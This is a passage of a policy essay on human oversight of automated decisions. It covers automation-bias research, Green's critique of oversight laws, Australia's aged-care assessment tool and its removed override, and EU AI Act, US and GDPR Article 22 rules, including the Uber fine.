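Even without such targets, employees may favour their employer. The EDPS reports on field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that safeguard, and others decided without AI. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the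 company had stated those interests. A caseworker with the same priorities might learn about Mr Doyle's dementia and still think first of the care budget.

A recommendation can also change the consequences a decision has for the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. One likely reason for the increase is that a judge who releases someone on official advice has some protection from blame if it goes wrong, while a judge who goes against the advice has none.

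Public pressure seems to work in a similar way. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra detentions brought little benefit.

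The freedom to override can also introduce unfairness. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Albright of a Kentucky reform that set a default bail decision for each level of risk. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms and uses the kind of evidence described above to argue that none of their three approaches to human oversight works. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion does not help if people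 override good advice and accept bad advice. The policies that require meaningful involvement call for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much, but the evidence suggests that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

Reviewing an algorithm's predictions is difficult partly because an agency usually adopts the algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check it. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in a 1983 paper about industrial automation.

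Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, if they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the score's quality, it should have examined the score instead of relying on judges to correct it.

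Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and the suppliers blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had certainly been careless, but the chief and the suppliers had given them an unreliable tool.

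Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs a lot of discretion should stay with people if the algorithm is untrustworthy. One that needs little could go mainly to a trustworthy algorithm, and too much human involvement might then make the decisions worse. In the other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if evidence showed that it improved their decisions.

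That evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor reviewers after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

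The bail study is a partial answer to Green, because one judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and a policy that removed human discretion would lose those judges' contribution. But Green could reply that an agency should then have to show, as his proposal requires, that its own reviewers are more like those judges than like the rest.

Green's argument is weaker where a system lacks the decisive fact. He says that an agency should change an algorithm that ignores something essential, or stop using it if that is not possible. But no form can cover everything that might matter, so this rule, read strictly, would exclude almost any system for home care. The practical remedy is often for someone to find out more. Much of Green's evidence comes from studies of people who have little information beyond what the algorithm has, which is when they can add the least.

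His default also favours human decisions without requiring similar proof that they work. Harris County's magistrates agreed on similar cases only slightly more often than if they had tossed coins, and no experiment was required before they were appointed. Laboratory tests also may not predict behaviour at work. Volunteers in experiments often anchor on the first number they see, but Lee and colleagues found no clear sign of this among admissions officers. A limited trial in the agency's own offices might be better evidence than a laboratory study, although any mistakes would affect real applicants.

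The legal scholar Johann Laux has the same doubts about reviewers but draws a different conclusion. As the EDPS sets out, Laux proposes building distrust into the institution. Organisations would have to justify their systems, as Green wants, but they would also rotate the people who oversee them, have several people make decisions together, limit each body's powers, let those affected go to court, and publish tests of how well oversight works. This approach does not depend on any single reviewer being reliable. It still needs evidence that it works, since extra scrutiny can push people towards the decision that is easiest to defend, as it did with the judges before elections.

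### Judging before seeing the advice

Making reviewers record their own view before they see the system's can reduce automation bias. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements about three defendants and assessed how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two correctly and the third incorrectly. Half of the participants saw its assessment before giving their own, and the other half gave their own first. In this and a second experiment, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own assessment.

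Other experiments had similar results. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the advice was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better than those who saw it first, though it still influenced them somewhat. In another, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. They were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards.

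Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's output is the best-tested of the remedies, but most participants were members of the public doing short tasks. It may also make people stick to their first opinion. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed people a computer's prediction after they had made their own, few changed their minds. Sticking to a first opinion helps when the advice is wrong, but most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. Judging first is therefore most promising when reviewers have information the system lacks.

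Hiding the score from caseworkers, as is done with Universal Credit advances, prevents them from copying it but also from learning from it when it is right.

### Time in proportion to the stakes

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time for each decision. It cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. It also cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose suppliers expected doctors to catch unsafe treatment recommendations, although many lacked the time or understanding to challenge them. Neither example shows how much extra time would help.

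An average time per case can also be misleading. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours to deal with 40 files, or ten and a half minutes each. If a phone call to a household takes 25 minutes, making that average a strict limit rules out every call. If the caseworker can instead deal with routine files in six minutes, three hours are left for calls, enough for seven. Managers therefore need to let staff move time from simple files to serious ones, which a target for files closed per hour discourages.

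### Recording reasons for agreement and disagreement

Many organisations ask staff to explain an override but not an agreement. Allegheny County, for instance, has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This may prevent careless changes, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice. Albright's findings suggest that such differences in burden matter, since a recommendation changed judges' decisions without giving them new information about the risk.

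Asking for a short reason either way would remove this imbalance. The evidence for doing so is indirect, and Green lists written justification among the measures that still need testing. Staff may also copy the same sentence into every file or give reasons that are not their real ones. For example, none of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy.

Written reasons can also help people find faulty forms and missing information, and this use is better supported. In Harris County, researchers used them to trace all 100 unexplained decisions to a faulty form or a missing fact. If several caseworkers at Mrs Doyle's authority wrote "husband at home but cannot help", managers would have grounds to change the question about other adults. A specific question such as "What did you learn that is not on the form?" would be more useful here than a box marked "comments".

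### Seeded errors and second reviewers

Reviewers who rarely see an error tend to stop looking for one. To counter this, airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then tell screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests that similar tests could keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions. It also cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias later. But Green notes that training and explicit instructions to check a system do not eliminate the problem.

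Seeded errors also let an authority measure detection. If it plants 50 wrong awards and caseworkers catch 30, it can estimate the detection rate at 60 percent, plus or minus roughly 14 points. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. A weapon is visible in the X-ray, but Mr Doyle's dementia appears nowhere in the file, so to test whether caseworkers would discover it, the authority would need a trained actor to answer the phone or a real case in which a home visit had already established the facts.

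A second reviewer can catch some of the errors the first one misses. If each independently catches 40 percent of errors, together they catch 64 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second sees the first one's decision, and reviewers who work in parallel, where neither sees the other's. Working in parallel prevents the first decision from biasing the second reviewer, but two people who read the same form may still make the same mistake. The authority would probably do better to have one caseworker read the file and the other phone the house.

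## When staff cannot change an automated result

A reviewer who notices a mistake can help only if the rules let them correct it. In Australia, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) chooses how much funding older people receive for home care. Since November 2025, the assessors who arrange this care have been unable to change the result, even when they think it is wrong. The software assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing help under Support at Home, the federal programme that pays for the care. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expected about half a million assessments this year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

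### From the visit to the funding level

An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers to a long set of questions. If an answer suggests a particular problem, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tools, such as scales for continence, depression or mobility. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs and that assessors do about 24 percent of assessments by phone.

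Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how well their current help meets their needs, which comes closer to Mrs Doyle's problem than asking who lives in the house. The third adds "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of someone else with the same abilities and help. The result is a Support at Home level, a place in a more basic programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help.

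HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insists the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That is accurate, since the software applies fixed rules and always assigns the same level to the same answers. But the rules come partly from data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers, but the third consists of regression equations that are not in the Rules. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that, to build the classification, experts estimated from assessment answers how much support people would need, so the target is an expert's estimate of need.

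Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Officials said the notes still matter because they help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how to use the funding. In Mrs Doyle's case, a note about her husband's dementia might change which services she was offered but not how much funding she had.

### How the override disappeared

Early versions of the tool had an override. It was available in 2022, when Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. A May 2025 guide still said assessors could accept or adjust the tool's results. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department planned to publish a new manual and phone the assessment organisations to explain it. The manual told assessors not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3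 to level 4.

The department's reason was that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level, so nobody has authority to approve a different one. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. If so, the May 2025 guide described a power that the government had already decided to remove. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had sat on the tool's design working group, called the system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

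Assessors may still use the override button to recommend a move to residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care. The software prompts them for a reason, and the department monitors whether they stay within the permitted uses.

Staff can also correct the answers. Each assessment goes to a delegate, who formally makes the decision. A senior official, asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result, said they checked whether assessors had filled in the tool as trained. In June 2026 the department prepared to let delegates send a finished assessment back for correction and see both the original and the revised result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "not really a fix".

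Reopening an assessment helps when the assessor missed something that the tool asks about. But an assessor who thinks a level is too low can also be tempted to look for answers that could reasonably score higher. Some of the resulting changes would be honest corrections, and others would be overrides disguised as facts about the applicant. The department says it will use the tool's results to refine the algorithm, and disguised overrides would make those results misleading. An open override would preserve the original answers and record the disagreement.

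### The review figures

People who disagree with a decision have 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026 (about 140 a month), compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 (about 14 a month).

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These categories total 541, which leaves 65 unexplained. An earlier count given to the Senate inquiry was about 800 requests, of which the department had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24.

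These figures support very different estimates of how often the tool is wrong. The department changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. But if assessments ran at the rate the minister expected, there were roughly 290,000 in those seven months, and the department changed fewer than one in 2,000. Neither figure is the error rate, because the first covers only people who objected and persisted, and the second counts everyone who did not object as correctly assessed.

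The figures are hard to interpret for two other reasons. The count given to senators covered requests about any decision by an assessment organisation, so some may not have concerned the funding level. Reviewers also presumably have to apply the same Rules as everyone else, so they can fix a wrong answer but not a badly drawn rule, and may have to affirm an award that gives someone too little care. The rise in requests is good evidence of dissatisfaction, though some of it may be with the new programme rather than the tool.

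### The Ombudsman's investigation and the trials

In an investigation published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for plain explanations, a route to review and public access to business rules and algorithms, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong.

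The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". In October 2025, a department official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model. Both descriptions can be right, because regression equations are easy to inspect once someone publishes them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this information to reproduce people's results.

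In its defence, the department cited about 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody trialled the algorithm before its launch. This is compatible with the department's account if the 2023 trial was a test of the questions, which gave the department data to build the algorithm.

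The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Fewer than 3 percent of assessments used the incontinence or depression scales, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Taylor Fry did not examine the modelling and mainly judged whether the data could support a classification that worked alongside existing funding assessments. It said it would be prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them directly affect funding. Its review did not cover whether the tool would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The 22,002 assessments are therefore reasonable evidence of a large sample, but they do not justify removing the override.

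Open Forum's critique adds that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and that these errors compound. Errors do accumulate when they share a cause, such as the assessor phoning when the person is having an unusually good day, but independent errors partly cancel out in a total. The critique's stronger objection is that no studies have compared the tool's assessments with the services people went on to use or how they fared.

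In its November 2026 interim report on the programme, a Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil Science also points out that an override would leave the flaws in the software.

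### The government's case for a binding result

The government mainly argues that discretion had made the old system unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told senators that people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors gave the highest of the old programme's four levels to 20 to 25 percent of approved applicants nationally, but to as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Some places may have had frailer applicants, but the difference in frailty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

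Pugh also said that the old programme gave some people more than they needed, citing $4 billion in unspent funds. This evidence is weaker, because people may leave money unspent when no care worker is available or when they are saving it for an emergency.

Rationing is another reason to limit overrides. If assessors raised 1,000 awards by $10,000 a year each, the extra $10 million could instead have paid for 400 people in the queue at $25,000 each. The assessor does not see those people when deciding an applicant's case. Overrides also tend to raise awards, because few applicants complain that they have been offered too much. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* quotes a Labor senator, Anita Green, who argued that an unfettered discretion would risk undermining fairness and slowing access.

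The government also points to shorter waits. Rae said the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months. This compares the new median with the longest of the old waits. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), gives an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, so the improvement is probably much smaller than this suggests.

Waits for funding also fell. By 30 June 2026, medium-priority applicants were waiting five to six months, down from eight to nine. But the government had released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26, which could have shortened the queue whatever software assigned the levels. Average waits can also fall while some people wait months longer because the tool's separate algorithm for setting priority wrongly rated them as medium instead of urgent.

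### Exceptions and escalation

On 3 June 2026 the government announced the first exception, a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were. The disease can destroy a person's ability to move, swallow and breathe within a few years, so an assessment of what someone can do today soon goes out of date. A named diagnosis is easy to verify and hard to abuse, much like Meehl's broken leg. The route does not help people who are declining just as fast for another reason.

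The opposition's health spokesperson, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to give qualified assessors a general power to vary the tool's results on clinical grounds. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the result was wrong. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill although Labor opposed it, and that Rae then promised the government would introduce its own mechanism. Ruston's bill stalled in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

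Parliament passed the government's alternative into law in October 2026, and it is due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for a person whose complex conditions it cannot properly assess. If a delegate in the department accepts the advice, the person gets what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

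The Ombudsman had made a broader recommendation that delegates be able to substitute their own decision whenever the outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation. According to The Weekly Times, the government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, and Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle".

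Escalation and override are, as Rae said, "importantly different". Escalation depends on whether the tool suits the person, while the Ombudsman's test depends on whether the result is right. A tool can suit a person and still give the wrong result, as could happen with Mrs Doyle. She needs help with washing, dressing and cooking, which any assessment tool can record, and the complicated condition is her husband's. A strict delegate might therefore find the tool suitable for her and leave her with four hours. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the escalation route sensible but wanted more detail on appeals and on what happens when a person's circumstances change.

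### Automated budgets for disability support

Australia may soon face the same problem in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, it is moving towards what critics call "robo-planning", in which computer-guided tools generate a person's budget after a needs assessment.

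Under the scheme's law, decision-makers have traditionally had to judge whether a support is "reasonable and necessary". This judgement is evaluative, because two people who agree on all the facts can still reach different answers. One way to automate it is for officials to set an amount for each set of facts in advance, as the aged care rules do. Software then only has to calculate, and anyone with the rules can check the sum. The other way is to keep the open question in the law and let software answer it for each person. A reviewer would then have no published formula to check the answer against and would have to make the judgement afresh.

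The second approach could be more flexible, particularly if the software can read a whole file. But an open standard is meant to have someone consider what the particular person needs, and it is hard to see who has done that if no official may depart from the software's answer. The first approach at least makes clear who is responsible, since officials wrote the amounts into the rules and voters can hold ministers to account for them.

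The government is also trying to cut the scheme's costs. The May 2026 budget projected savings of $37.8 billion over four years, and an NDIS reform bill kept most of the proposed cuts. A Senate committee recommended passing the bill with further clarifications, but its members disagreed sharply, according to Ability News. The Coalition thought the bill was underdeveloped, and the Greens wanted it withdrawn. On 17 August, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill was expected to pass that week with Coalition support.

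Savings on this scale make the rules on overrides more important. A government that uses a formula can reduce thousands of budgets by changing one threshold, and staff who see the effects cannot soften them. A treasury might see this as an advantage because it makes spending predictable. A participant whose circumstances the formula misses can only give new answers or appeal.

### Designs between no override and free override

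An agency can let staff change results without giving them complete freedom. Suppose ten assessors each handle 100 awards, of which 10 are too low and 90 are correct. With no limits on changes, each assessor would raise 6 of the 10 low awards but also 9 of the 90 correct ones. The table compares five arrangements using these invented figures.

| Arrangement | Low awards corrected | Right awards raised by mistake | Wrong awards at the end |
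|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Free override | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Second sign-off | 48 | 27 | 79 |
| Escalation for complex conditions | 16 | 9 | 93 |
| Five overrides per assessor, strongest cases first | 40 | 10 | 70 |

In the example, a colleague giving second sign-off approves 80 percent of the justified changes and 30 percent of the mistaken ones. Under escalation, the same colleague reviews only a third of the cases. In the last row, each assessor chooses to raise five awards, four of which are too low.

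Free override produces the most wrong awards but leaves the fewest people short of care. Compared with no override, it corrects 60 low awards and creates 90 excessive ones, so it is better if a low award is more than one and a half times as bad as an excessive one. Compared with second sign-off, it corrects 12 more low awards and creates 63 more excessive ones, so a low award would have to be more than five times as bad for free override to be better. People who agree about how accurate assessors are may therefore still disagree about overrides, because they differ on how much worse it is to leave someone without care than to overspend.

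Asking assessors to give reasons for an override is the easiest restriction to introduce. The Australian software already asks for reasons for the overrides it permits, so the department could extend this to home support levels without designing anything new. The reasons would also show which facts the questions keep missing, as the magistrates' notes did in Harris County, though having to write them may deter a busy assessor from making a justified override.

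A second sign-off would also fit the existing system, because every assessment already goes to a delegate. The Ombudsman's recommendation would work this way if the assessor proposed a change and the delegate decided on it, whereas Ruston's bill would let assessors make changes themselves. The delegate would need to do more than reread the answers. Otherwise, they might reject justified changes along with mistaken ones.

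In the example, escalation is the most restrictive of these designs, mainly because its entry test excludes two-thirds of the cases before anyone considers whether the award is right. A broader test would bring its results closer to those of second sign-off, but would take more staff time. Escalation makes most sense where an exception needs expertise that ordinary assessors lack, as with a rare disease.

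A limited allowance lets assessors act on their own judgement but makes them choose which cases to change. It does best in the table only because the assessors can tell which of their cases are strongest. If they picked five at random from the 15 they wanted to change, they would correct 20 low awards but mistakenly raise 30 correct ones, leaving 110 wrong awards, more than with no override. An agency would therefore have to check whether the changes its assessors are most confident about are the ones most likely to be right.

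Allowances can also lead to unequal treatment. An assessor with many couples like the Doyles in their district will run out sooner than one with few, and an applicant at the end of the month may find nothing left. An agency could reduce this problem by letting a team share its allowance and keeping some in reserve. It could also set the limit in money instead of cases, which would keep spending predictable but favour small corrections over large ones. Mrs Doyle needs another six hours a week, and her caseworker might be able to help two other applicants for the cost of correcting her award.

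## How the law sorts systems by risk and tests human involvement

Australia's rules on overrides apply to a single programme, but most organisations that automate decisions also have to follow more general laws. Regulators have to decide whether a system needs strict safeguards, based on the risk of the system as a whole rather than individual cases. They also have to decide whether a person was involved enough in a decision to exempt it from the rules on automated decisions. An organisation can point to a human reviewer to argue for lighter treatment on both questions, so the outcome depends heavily on how closely anyone examines what the reviewer does.

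### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the provider, usually the company that developed a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision system meets this definition. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Mrs Doyle's points table would probably fall outside the Act if it were used in an EU country.

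For software that meets the definition, an annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services. The European Commission gives the example of a system that local authorities use to share out limited hours of home care. Another example is a system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefit. A case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent, but the system is still high-risk because a flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay and possible refusal.

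Organisations may use high-risk systems if they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid these requirements if it intends the system only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
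- prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or reliability. The provider itself judges whether an exception applies, but it has to document its reasoning and show it to the authorities if they ask.

The draft guidelines state that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. A tool that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than prepare for the decision, regardless of who signs it. A provider also cannot avoid the class by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would assess their combined effect.

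Human review can still indirectly help a provider qualify for an exemption. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The provider can instruct handlers to do this, but the deployer sets their caseload. A handler with two minutes for each file will probably read the summary and skip the reports, and the tool will then have much more influence than the Commission assumed.

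The guidelines are not binding, and most of these duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems. Some systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

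### Classifying a system before anyone uses it

The provider has to classify a system by its intended purpose before selling it or putting it into service. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use" set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The classification can therefore reflect only the deployment context the provider expects.

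Some later changes do alter the legal position. A council that bought a general writing assistant and then used it to rank applicants for home care could take on the duties of a provider, because it gave the system a high-risk purpose. The original provider might already have had those duties if it marketed the assistant for every kind of work without clearly excluding such uses. But a council that doubled its caseworkers' caseloads, or moved a tool from a town to a remote valley, would not change the tool's intended purpose, so its risk class would stay the same.

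A fixed risk class lets providers know which requirements apply while they can still change the design. Companies selling across the EU would struggle if the class varied with each customer's staffing. A fixed class also makes evasion harder, since a deployer cannot lower it by promising to check the results carefully.

The Act addresses the setting in which a high-risk system is used through a separate duty to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations providing public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected and harmed, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must update this information when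 circumstances change.

This duty could reveal the problem with a remote valley or an overloaded office, but it applies only to systems in the high-risk class. Deployment context therefore has the least legal weight for systems that their providers have already judged safe. If the provider of the medical summary tool claims an exemption, for example, the council that buys it does not have to carry out the assessment that might show that nobody has time to read the reports.

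### The argument over US border surveillance

The US rule for federal agencies gives human review more weight. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

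*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises how the Department of Homeland Security applies this definition. Froude is a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward. The department's inventory of AI tools includes several that the White House memo presumes to be high-impact, but the department declined to classify them that way, saying that its staff do not rely fully on the output.

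As Froude reports it, this reasoning applies the wrong test. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so the AI output can be one of those bases even if the agency also relies on other evidence. The EU's benefits example has the opposite result, because flagging a claim for fraud makes the tool high-risk even when a person investigates and decides the claim.

One of the disputed tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border, identifies objects that are likely to be people, and alerts agents. The department argues that the tower merely alerts agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers.

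Both sides are partly right, because they have different decisions in mind. An arrest may rest mainly on what agents observe at the scene, but the decision to send them there rests mainly on the alert. Froude's more general claim, that people cannot judge independently of an output they have seen, is too strong, since university admissions officers showed no clear sign of following the scores in front of them. The criticism of the towers does not depend on that claim.

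### Article 22 and token review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not the software involved counts as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically rejecting an online credit application has a similarly significant one. Article 22 would cover Mrs Doyle's points table, although the AI Act probably would not.

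*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions that allow an organisation to make such a decision without human involvement: a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

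The EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", so that organisations can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. This rules out careless approval, but a caseworker who studied only Mrs Doyle's form could still meet the standard.

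In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person formally sign off on a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 because the lender made the final decision, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

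The ruling focuses on how much the final decision-maker relied on the score, but people can disagree about how much reliance counts as "draws strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly meets the description. It is less clear whether a lender meets it if they read the score alongside bank statements and a letter from an employer, and often disagree with the score.

### The Uber fine

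On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, in a case about drivers who lost access to their work. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. A French human rights group took the complaints to the French regulator, and the Dutch authority handled them because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

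The Dutch authority found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the practices.

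Uber disputes important parts of this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, were usually brief and that software never permanently deactivated drivers on its own. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, so it does not show how many people the automated decisions affected. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

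The fine reflects Uber's size as well as the harm. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4 percent.

The case may do little to define a token review. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), describes the problem as a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority did not have to decide how much human attention would have been enough. It had consulted on that question in 2025, proposing that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when warranted.

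Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal makes clear that an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

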